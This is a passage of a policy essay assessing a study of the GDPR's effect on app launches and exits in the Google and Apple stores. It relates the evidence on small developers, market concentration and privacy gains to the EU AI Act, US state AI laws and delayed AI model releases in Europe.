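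But launches on Apple's store were already falling. Ariel counted 755,000 new iPhone and iPad apps in 2017, 29 percent fewer than in 2016 and the first annual fall since the store opened. Apple was enforcing its review guidelines more strictly that year and had removed old apps that didn't support its newer 64-bit devices. Price (2018) reported in *The Number of Apps in Apple's App Store Declined* that Apple also removed clones of existing apps. Ariel links the stricter reviews to the drop in the store's total number of apps, not directly to the fall in launches, but rejecting a clone also prevents a launch.

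By Ariel's figures, launches in Apple's store fell from about 265,000 a quarter in 2016 to 190,000 in 2017. Android launches rose by 17 percent in 2017, even though the GDPR was going to apply to both stores. If Apple's figure was down to 100,000 by late 2018, nearly half of the decline since 2016 had happened by 2017, when developers were hardly discussing the GDPR.

AppMonsta's data probably understate that earlier decline. They include launch dates only for apps still available in January 2018 or later, so an app launched in 2016 and removed in 2017 is missing. That would make the count of 2016 launches too low.

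The Android counts differ as well. Appfigures' 1.5 million launches in 2017 average about 375,000 a quarter, nearly twice the figure from Janßen and colleagues. Appfigures includes any app that was available for at least a day, while the study could miss apps that disappeared between its quarterly checks or that Google never suggested. The study also counted 2.8 million apps in the store at the end of 2017, compared with Appfigures' 3.6 million. If many of the launches the study missed were short-lived spam, its lower launch count may better reflect what users lost.

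Google's own rules probably reduced launches too. Google rejected over 55 percent more submissions in 2018 than in 2017, and from August it required new apps to target Android 8.0 or higher. That requirement made it harder to release apps built from old code, but it came too late to explain why launches were falling before the GDPR took effect.

In June 2018 Google also changed how the Play Store suggested apps, and some developers complained of a sudden drop in downloads. The change may have hidden some launches from the study, but judging by AppBrain's counts, it probably isn't the main explanation.

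Launches remained low in 2020, but Google had introduced its own 64-bit requirement in August 2019 and had warned developers that reviews could take a week or longer.

### What the evidence supports

The critics have the stronger case on exits, although they haven't proved that Google was responsible for most of them. The study's own survey of German developers supports their case. Its roughly 650 respondents had published an average of 5.8 apps each, and 27 percent of those apps, or about 1,000, were no longer available. Only 6.5 percent of the respondents, or about 42 people, had permanently deleted an app because of the GDPR. They would have had to delete about a dozen each to account for even half of the missing apps, although the survey missed developers who had already quit.

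Google's records could show whether Google or the developer removed each app, and Kollnig and Binns called on the company to publish more about its removals. Google now releases annual totals. A Surfshark analysis reproduced in Mr Branding's *Google and Apple removed over 2 million apps in 2025* (2026) put Google's removals that year at over 2 million. No later study seems to have separated the apps Google removed in 2018 from those developers withdrew.

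Janßen and colleagues have a stronger case on launches. Several sources show a large fall, it affected both stores, and some developers said that the GDPR had made them hold back a finished app. But both stores were also tightening their own rules, and the study can't separate those effects from the law's. The law's effect could also have been larger than the measured 47 percent fall, because Android launches were growing in 2017 and might otherwise have kept growing.

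## What the study can say about small developers and AI regulation

Within weeks of the study's publication, American think tanks were using it to argue about privacy law. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation made it the "Fact of the Week" in *More Than One-Third of All Apps Left the Google Play Store* (Clay, 2022), and told readers that the apps "were forced to exit the marketplace". The study doesn't support "forced", since Google itself may have removed many of the apps.

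In *Unintended Consequences*, Pethokoukis (2022), who writes for the American Enterprise Institute, called findings of this kind "a caution flag for American policymakers" who wanted similar rules, but added that they didn't necessarily make the GDPR a mistake. The magazine Reason, in *Study: Europe's Aggressive Privacy Regulations Are Killing App Innovation*, reported the results alongside an older warning that the law would entrench the biggest technology companies. A former member of the European Parliament later made the same connection on the blog Silicon Continent, citing the study and arguing that the GDPR was also holding back European AI.

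The argument that regulation hurts small developers is now common in the American debate over AI laws, but few speakers seem to cite this study. In May 2025, when Congress was considering a moratorium on state AI laws, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, wrote that "Europe decimated its digital technology sector with over-regulation" and warned of the harm to "Little Tech" (*Adam Thierer Testimony*). He did not cite the app study. In September, he asked Congress to override many state AI laws and quoted the remark that "paperwork favors the powerful" (*Submitted Statement of Adam Thierer*, 2025).

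At a Senate hearing on privacy that July, Joel Thayer said that sweeping privacy laws have "the unintended consequence of entrenching incumbents" (*Testimony of Joel Thayer*, 2025). He relied on a study of Google's market share, and supported a federal privacy law narrower than the GDPR. An opinion piece in Fortune, *America's AI regulatory patchwork is crushing startups and helping China* (2026), applied the argument to state AI rules: "Incumbent tech giants maintain compliance departments that dwarf entire startups."

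### Why small developers might suffer most

Fixed compliance costs burden the smallest developers most. If legal advice costs 3,000 euros, a developer whose only app earns 6,000 euros loses half the revenue, while a firm with 300 apps pays the same fee, or 10 euros per app. Because hits are hard to predict, fewer launches mean fewer hits, as Waldfogel stressed in the Technology Policy Institute interview. If small developers account for many of those launches, a law that discourages them could end some hobby projects that would have grown into rivals of Google and Meta.

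But not every cost is fixed. Some of the German developers surveyed by Janßen and colleagues had to update the privacy information for every app that didn't yet comply, which takes longer for a developer with many apps. Silicon Continent cites survey estimates that put the cost at $1.3 million for small companies and $70 million for larger ones. Smaller companies may still pay more in proportion to their revenue, but the total rises with size, and neither figure applies to people who make apps in their spare time.

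Legal uncertainty may matter as much as the cost of compliance. One German developer reported removing several small apps "in order to minimize the risk" because the legal situation was unclear. A hobbyist who, unlike a large company, has no in-house lawyers to interpret an ambiguous rule may find it easier to give up.

The study doesn't measure compliance costs directly. In its main model, average usage per app rises from 222 to 292 in the long run. Assuming that revenue per user stays the same, Janßen and colleagues infer that the cost of an app also rises by 31 percent. This is an average per app, so it can't show whether a developer with one app pays more than a developer with fifty.

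### Fewer apps and stronger incumbents

The study counts apps, not firms, so a studio that cut its releases from ten games a year to five would look the same in the data as five hobbyists who each abandoned an app. Janßen and colleagues don't report how large developers were when they launched their apps, or what share of usage the largest companies held before and after the law.

The study's model doesn't include large companies with special advantages. In the main version, developers make no profit before or after the GDPR, so no incumbent can gain from it. In the version where developers have slight foresight, the upper limit on their combined profits falls by 58 percent, from $11.7 billion to $4.9 billion. The surviving apps get more users, but the model doesn't distinguish between apps owned by large companies and those owned by small developers.

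The mass exit can't have strengthened incumbents much, because the apps that left had so few users. The apps that never launched could matter more if some of them would have become serious competitors. Showing that would require data on who owned the successful apps in later years.

Janßen and colleagues treat market concentration as separate from the GDPR's effect on app launches and cite other research for it. Waldfogel made the same distinction in the interview, saying that users may prefer to trust large, familiar companies with their data, which could increase those companies' market share even if launches stayed the same.

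### Evidence on small firms and market share

The clearest evidence of concentration is among the companies that supply websites with advertising, analytics and similar tools. Silicon Continent describes a study by Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, which found that websites used 15 percent fewer of these suppliers after the GDPR took effect and were more likely to keep the leading ones. Concentration rose by 17 percent, and Google and Facebook gained most. The effect weakened over time but persisted in the category regulators cared about most.

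This supports part of Thayer's claim, but the mechanism differs from the one in the app study. Google gained because websites dropped its smaller competitors, not because those competitors never launched. The evidence also comes from a market where personal data is often the product itself, which isn't true of many phone apps.

Other studies compare firms of different sizes. In *Regulatory uncertainty is what actually holds back innovation*, Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen (2026) cite research covering 61 countries. It found that after the GDPR, profits fell by an average of 8 percent and sales by 2 percent at firms that depended heavily on EU markets. Small technology firms had larger declines, while big IT service providers had no significant decline. This is more direct evidence for the small-developer argument than a count of apps, although a fall in profits doesn't mean that the firms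 closed or lost market share.

The pattern is less clear for websites. *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Usage* (2024) estimates the law's effect on each site by comparing its traffic with a prediction based on unaffected sites. Small sites were vulnerable, but the effect didn't change steadily with size. The comparison between small and large sites is only descriptive, because they also differ in other ways.

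EU start-ups also lost some American investment. After May 2018, the monthly number of EU deals led by US investors fell by 21 percent relative to US deals, and the money invested fell by 13 percent, according to the NBER summary *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment*. The data cover 24 EU countries from 2014 to 2019, according to PPC Land's *How Europe's privacy gamble is costing billions in lost tech investment*. EU investors did not significantly reduce their deals, and the decline in American investment later eased. Unlike the app study, the investment study has a comparison group, but investors back only a small and unusual minority of developers.

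The case that the GDPR harms innovation doesn't depend on the app study. In *Innovation and the GDPR*, a peer-reviewed February 2026 survey of the evidence, Martin and von Grafenstein find the Oxford critics' objections to the app study serious, including the one about the store clean-up. They still conclude that the law has significantly harmed innovation in Europe. Among other evidence, they cite research on German firms up to 2020 that found no fall in total innovation but a shift in the kind of innovation. Sales from entirely new products fell by 0.9 percent, while sales from products new only to the firm rose by 1.8 percent. Smaller and younger firms were among those driving the shift. These changes are far smaller than a halving of app launches.

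### Whether the privacy gains justify the cost

Janßen and colleagues write that they are "hesitant to draw policy conclusions" about the GDPR from their results alone. They say a full assessment must also count the privacy benefits and the law's other side effects. Waldfogel said in the interview that the study didn't show that the GDPR was "necessarily bad", only that it had a drawback. He wanted supporters of the law to set out what they thought the benefits were worth, and to be honest about which ones they could prove.

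Some of the GDPR's benefits are measurable. Martin and von Grafenstein cite a study of third-party cookies, the small files that let outside companies follow people between websites. European news and media sites served European visitors about 87 of these cookies just before the GDPR applied and 32 just after. The number then rose to 58, a third below where it started.

The evidence on trackers is weaker. In *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Tracking* (2024), publishers affected by the law went from 16.6 trackers on average to 22.8, while the control group went from 9.3 to 19.4. The affected publishers added about four fewer trackers each than the control group. But the control group started much lower and may have been catching up. Martin and von Grafenstein raise this objection against a study with the same pattern. Johnson (2023) concludes in a review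 of the research that the GDPR brought some objective privacy improvements, although most studies found harm to firms.

Supporters of the law also see benefits that tracker counts don't measure. According to *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025), the law encourages companies to manage data properly, keep its use in-house and involve people in decisions, though it also favours companies with a direct relationship to consumers over third-party advertisers. Some of the concentration may therefore result from limits on how widely personal data spreads, and not only from the cost of paperwork.

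The privacy group noyb sees the matter as one of rights. In *AI: EU Member States plan "digital expropriation" of Europeans*, it objects to a proposal that it says would put AI companies' profits above fundamental rights. Someone with that view can accept every figure in the app study and still support the GDPR. Similarly, few people would judge a ban on child labour by how many factories closed.

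### What carries over to AI laws

Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen warn against generalising from the GDPR to all technology regulation. How similar an AI law's effects would be to the GDPR's depends on whom the law covers, what it requires of small developers, and how much their products cost to launch.

The GDPR's main duties apply to developers of any size who handle personal data. The EU's AI Act, which came into force in 2024, ties its duties mainly to risk. It bans a few uses, places heavy requirements on systems used in areas such as hiring, and places almost none on most simple applications. California's 2025 law on the most advanced AI models reserved its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so those duties can't fall directly on a hobbyist.

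The laws also differ in how they cap fines, since the GDPR applies the higher of its two limits and the AI Act applies the lower one for small firms. The AI Act's limits for a banned use of AI are 35 million euros and 7 percent of turnover, so a small developer with 100,000 euros in turnover would risk at most 7,000 euros, which is much less frightening than the GDPR's headline figure of 20 million euros.

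Whether a compliance bill stops a project depends on the rest of the budget. Training a leading AI model costs many millions of dollars, so another $100,000 would rarely decide whether a company goes ahead. The same bill would end most hobby projects that use somebody else's model. The app study is more relevant to these hobbyists, who resemble the people who filled the Play Store in 2017.

Access to data may give large AI companies a bigger advantage than their legal departments do. Martin and von Grafenstein describe research on makers of voice-controlled AI products, which found that after California passed its consumer privacy law, companies with large data stores of their own made greater gains in customer satisfaction and financial performance. Cheaper legal advice for start-ups wouldn't remove an advantage that comes from data.

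The AI Act is still taking effect in stages. Its transparency rules and the European AI Office's powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models began to apply in August 2026 (Buza and Vaithyanathan, 2026, *Global Digital Policy Roundup*). In November 2025, the Commission had proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, due in summer 2026, until the necessary standards were ready. It also proposed changing the GDPR to make it easier for companies to train AI on personal data (Tsai, 2025, *Europe Scaling Back GDPR and AI Laws*).

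An EU ban on AI apps that produce fake nude images took effect on 2 December 2026, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*. The ban is meant to make these apps disappear, so a study that only counted apps would record the law's success as a loss. The Commission is also questioning Google and Apple about how such apps reach users. If the stores remove them, researchers will again find it hard to separate the law's effect from the stores' own decisions.

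### Delays to AI models in Europe

*Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, by the research organisation GovAI, measures how often companies release AI models later in Europe than in the United States, or withhold them from Europe. Of 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026, the companies delayed or withheld 11 percent in the EU and 7 percent in the UK. Meta had the highest rate, at about 26 percent in the EU.

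Of the 68 cases in the EU and UK, GovAI tentatively attributes 56 mainly to regulation and nine to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power or missing language support. Data protection law was the main obstacle, especially where companies had trained models on personal data. GovAI based these judgments on public sources, and a company may prefer to blame a regulator rather than admit that its product wasn't ready.

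GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused any of the delays. But the Act's rules for general-purpose models had applied for only the last ten months of the period and weren't yet enforceable. In the first five months of 2026, the companies didn't delay or withhold any publicly released model in the EU or UK, although they limited some specialised models to selected users.

The EU and UK have broadly similar data protection laws, yet the EU had more delays. GovAI attributes the difference to EU regulators enforcing the rules more aggressively and taking longer to clarify how they applied to AI. This fits Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen's argument that uncertainty about rules discourages innovation more consistently than regulation itself does.

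All four companies can afford lawyers, so their delays are weak evidence of what a small developer can afford. A late release by OpenAI is also easy to see because the model has already appeared in the United States. If a start-up abandons its product before launch, there is no earlier release to reveal the loss. The record could overstate the harm of regulation to small developers if regulators mostly pursue large companies, or understate it if small developers give up early.

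Small developers also depend on the large companies' models. A delayed release in Europe can hold up everyone who wants to build on the new model, and the industry group ACT | The App Association complains of slow access to leading models. But the delay can also give a European competitor a few months without its strongest rival.

Surveys of small firms fill only part of the gap. Semafor's *Europe’s AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds* describes a 2025 survey in which a third of European developers at small technology companies had removed or downgraded features to comply with requirements, while 60 percent had made no such changes. That survey, like the one of German app developers, could reach only developers still in business.

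The GDPR's main duties apply to companies of all sizes. Laws that exempt small companies could eventually provide better evidence, because researchers can compare developers just above the size threshold with those just below it.
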